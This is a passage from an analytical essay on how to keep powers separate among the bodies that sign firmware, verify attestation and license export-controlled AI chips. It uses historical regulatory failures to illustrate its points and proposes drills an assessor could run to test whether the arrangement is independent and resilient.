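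An assessor also learns little by asking Nvidia whether it has received such an order, because a company under a gag may have to give the same answer as one that has received nothing. In Apple's case, the public sign was that a security feature disappeared in one country. For chips, it could be that the number of signatures made with the firmware key doesn't match the number of published releases. Auditors from two countries should compare these numbers, since a single government may be unable to gag them both.

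### A regulator that cannot judge what it signs

BIS could also lose its independence without receiving an order, if its staff did not understand the policies Nvidia drafted for them. This happened to the Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling. In 2009 it approved BP's plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the local wildlife, although none live there, and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers, and BP's well leaked for 87 days.

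The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that BP's plan had copied wildlife material, including the references to walruses, from federal websites without checking that it applied to the Gulf. This mistake did not cause the explosion, but any competent reader at the agency would have sent the plan back.

A dependent regulator tends to approve long documents quickly, ask few questions and rely on the vendor to explain the answers. These signs don't prove dependence, because a good draft also needs few corrections. An assessor could get clearer evidence by planting ten errors in a draft policy file, with the consent of the heads of BIS and Nvidia. One error might list a timing server 300 kilometers from its true position, and another might add the fingerprint of a firmware version that Nvidia had withdrawn.

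The design fails if BIS signs a file with a planted error that would change which chips pass. This is a demanding standard for one reviewer. Even with a 90% chance of catching each error, one reviewer would catch all ten only 35% of the time. Two such reviewers working independently would, between them, catch all ten about 90% of the time.

### Separate parties with the same supplier

Five signers in five countries may keep their keys in devices that share a flawed component. In October 2017, researchers revealed that software from Infineon, a German chipmaker, generated encryption keys with a recognizable pattern. An attacker could use that pattern to calculate a private key from the public key alone. The researchers estimated that this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing for a common key size.

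Infineon's flawed software was in smart cards, laptops and security keys from many brands, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards because of it. A group that had bought a different brand for each signer to avoid a shared weakness could still have had the same flaw in every device. As the example of five signers showed, a higher threshold is nearly useless if one event subverts all of them.

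Shared cloud servers create a similar risk of shutdown. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia disrupted services including Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks. If the issuer, its standby and the verifier all rented servers there, a fault like that could stop renewals for every fleet at once. Amazon also rents out AI chips, so the verifier could be storing its evidence on the computers of a company it was supposed to check.

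The assessor should ask each party separately for a list of its suppliers, including the maker of the component that generates its keys and any contractor with administrator access. A supplier that appears on two lists may be harmless if, for example, it sells only office furniture. For other shared suppliers, the assessor can block the supplier's service to a small test fleet of chips and see whether the standby issuer works. The design fails if a single supplier could copy enough keys to approve a policy, or if the test chips stop because the main and standby issuers failed together.

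### Jobs, fees and long acquaintance

An inspector can be legally independent of a company and still hope to work there. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American audit firms by re-examining a sample of their audits. In 2015 KPMG, which had done badly in these inspections, hired one of the board's employees, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board would examine. Over the next two years KPMG obtained more such information from two other inspectors, one who soon joined the firm and one who hoped to. KPMG staff improved the paperwork for the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its employees on training exams.

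If a laboratory employee told the provider which 100 AI chips the laboratory would challenge in next month's re-check, the provider could ship any of the others abroad without that re-check detecting it. A long ban on staff moving between the laboratory and the provider would help, but it would also make skilled staff harder to recruit. It would be better for the laboratory to draw each sample minutes before sending the challenges, so that employees have no list to leak in advance.

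Fees and familiarity can have the same effect even if no one leaks a document. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US bank regulator, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid 12% to 15% of the agency's budget. Senate investigators found that the agency's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. The agency's managers did little to make the bank correct them, and they hindered a second regulator that wanted to conduct its own examination. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Paying verifiers from a central pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, would end their dependence on fees from the companies they check, but they could still become too friendly with those companies.

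The bank's examiners had written down problems that never changed a decision, and an assessor should look for the same pattern in chip records. Random assignment also allows a statistical test. Suppose three verifiers share the provider's 10,000 monthly checks at random, and about one honest check in a thousand fails by mistake. Each verifier should then report about ten failures every three months. The chance that a verifier that was really checking would report none in that time is about 1 in 22,000, so BIS should assume that a verifier that reports none is not really checking.

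Such tests can't check for some kinds of collusion, because an assessor can't run a drill on two governments. Aarne and Petrie note that if two rival blocs each supply one of a device's security processors, countries outside both can trust the device only as long as they trust the blocs not to collude. An assessor can still look for a motive to collude.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Further dividing the powers reduces many of these risks but makes it easier for each body to wait for another to act. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from a river, and the water corroded old pipes and picked up lead. The city ran the treatment plant, the state enforced the drinking water rules, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversaw the state. In June 2015 an EPA scientist warned in a memo that lead levels were high and that the city was not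 treating the water to prevent corrosion. The EPA did not issue an emergency order until January 2016. Its inspector general later concluded that the agency had the authority and enough information to act seven months earlier. The EPA's regional officials had thought the state's involvement prevented them from stepping in.

A chip system with five careful organizations could fail in the same way. Suppose 500 of the provider's chips are moved to another country and stop answering. The laboratory reports the lost contact to the verifier, which asks the landmark operator to look for a network fault. BIS waits for the verifier's verdict. The chips keep running abroad because the issuer renews their licenses until BIS suspends the fleet, even though every organization has followed the rules.

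Records of past warnings show whether this is likely. If many have no named owner and no deadline, the system probably relies on goodwill. The agreement should name one party that must act if nobody else has done so within, say, three days. That party should be able to take only temporary steps, such as cutting the fleet to seven-day licenses, or it would become the real authority over every doubtful case.

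An assessor can test this by giving a realistic warning to the party least able to act on it, such as the landmark operator, and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can. The design fails the test if nobody who can act has decided whether to do so before the affected chips next renew their licenses.

### Pairs of powers that must stay apart

A full assessment should start with documents and move to drills only if the documents show no obvious overlap. The first step is to list who holds each power and compare the list with this table. Two powers overlap if one person, owner, government or supplier could control both, even if separate organizations formally hold them.

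| Powers to keep apart | What someone with both could do |
|---|---|
| Signing firmware and approving the list of expected firmware | Install firmware that misreports, and have it pass |
| Installing identity keys and checking attestation | Pass chips that do not exist, or copies of real ones |
| Signing the policy and checking attestation | Apply an unpublished rule that nobody else can detect |
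| Checking attestation and acting on violations | Accuse an owner and punish it on the same word |
| Approving fleets and issuing licenses | License a smuggled chip with no second approval |
| Issuing licenses and keeping the only log of requests | Stall or forge licenses without leaving a record |

A design with any overlap fails as a permanent arrangement. Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia described it in November 2026, would fail the first two rows if BIS relied on it alone. The design in which Nvidia runs the servers and BIS signs the policy would still fail the second row, because Nvidia would install the identity keys and run the checks. Inspectors and an outside laboratory make that tolerable for a few years, but an assessor should ask for the date when another operator will take over.

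### Tracing ownership and jurisdiction

The company named on a contract may have hidden owners. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, some of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein, and they could read many of its customers' messages. An assessor should therefore trace every key holder and key-storage supplier to named people or a named government. If the assessor can trace a party only as far as a trust with secret beneficiaries, that party should not hold a key.

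To assess legal jurisdiction, the assessor can record where each key's storage device is, where the people who can operate it live, and where the parent company has its headquarters. A government that has legal power over the device, the people or the company may be able to use the key. If BIS, Nvidia and an American university laboratory divide the powers, all of them are subject to American law. That division can protect the cloud provider from favoritism by Nvidia, but it offers much less protection from the US government. A design presented as protecting equally well against both fails the assessment.

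### The drills

The heads of all the organizations should agree to the drills in advance without knowing the dates. Most of the tests can use a small fleet, perhaps 20 of the provider's chips running unimportant work.

In the *refusal drill*, a senior official sends the issuer an urgent but improper order, such as to license a chip that isn't on the approved list. The issuer's staff should refuse. The official then spends a week trying to get around them by calling their managers, asking the vendor for special firmware, or approaching the standby issuer. The design fails if the chip runs by any route. In the second half, the issuer refuses valid requests from the test fleet, and the other parties have to restore service before the licenses expire. If the chips stop, the design allows the issuer to shut down the owner's business by refusing to issue licenses.

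*Planted false reports* test whether the re-checks work. With the provider's consent, the assessor disconnects some idle chips for a day while the verifier's records continue to show them as passing. If the laboratory challenges a random 100 of the 10,000 chips, the assessor needs to disconnect about 300 for a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one. If the assessor disconnected only ten, the sample would probably miss them all by chance. The design fails if the laboratory challenges disconnected chips and still reports no problems. If the sample includes none of the 300, the assessor should repeat the test.

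The assessor should also plant a few false accusations against compliant chips. The design fails if BIS suspends the fleet before anyone has re-checked the evidence. Before either test, the assessor should give an outside judge a sealed list of the planted reports. The judge can then stop any real punishment, and a corrupt verifier cannot later pass off its own false report as part of the drill. Such tests can reveal more than a review of procedures. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

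The assessor should run the *key-loss exercise* without warning, visiting a randomly chosen signer, sealing that signer's key in a tamper-evident bag and starting a timer. The remaining signers then have to approve the next test policy, replace the missing key and show that chips reject the old key. If chips renew a week before their licenses expire, the signers have seven days. Under a three-of-five rule, the assessor should then repeat the exercise with two keys missing, which the rule is supposed to tolerate. The design fails if the test chips stop in either case.

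Sometimes the signers will meet the deadline by improvising, for example by lending their credentials to colleagues, as ICANN's officers did in 2020. The assessor should record this as a failure unless the emergency plan allowed it. It is a more serious failure if someone produces a copy of the missing key and that copy is not on any inventory. Licensing would continue, but nobody would know how many other copies exist or who has them.
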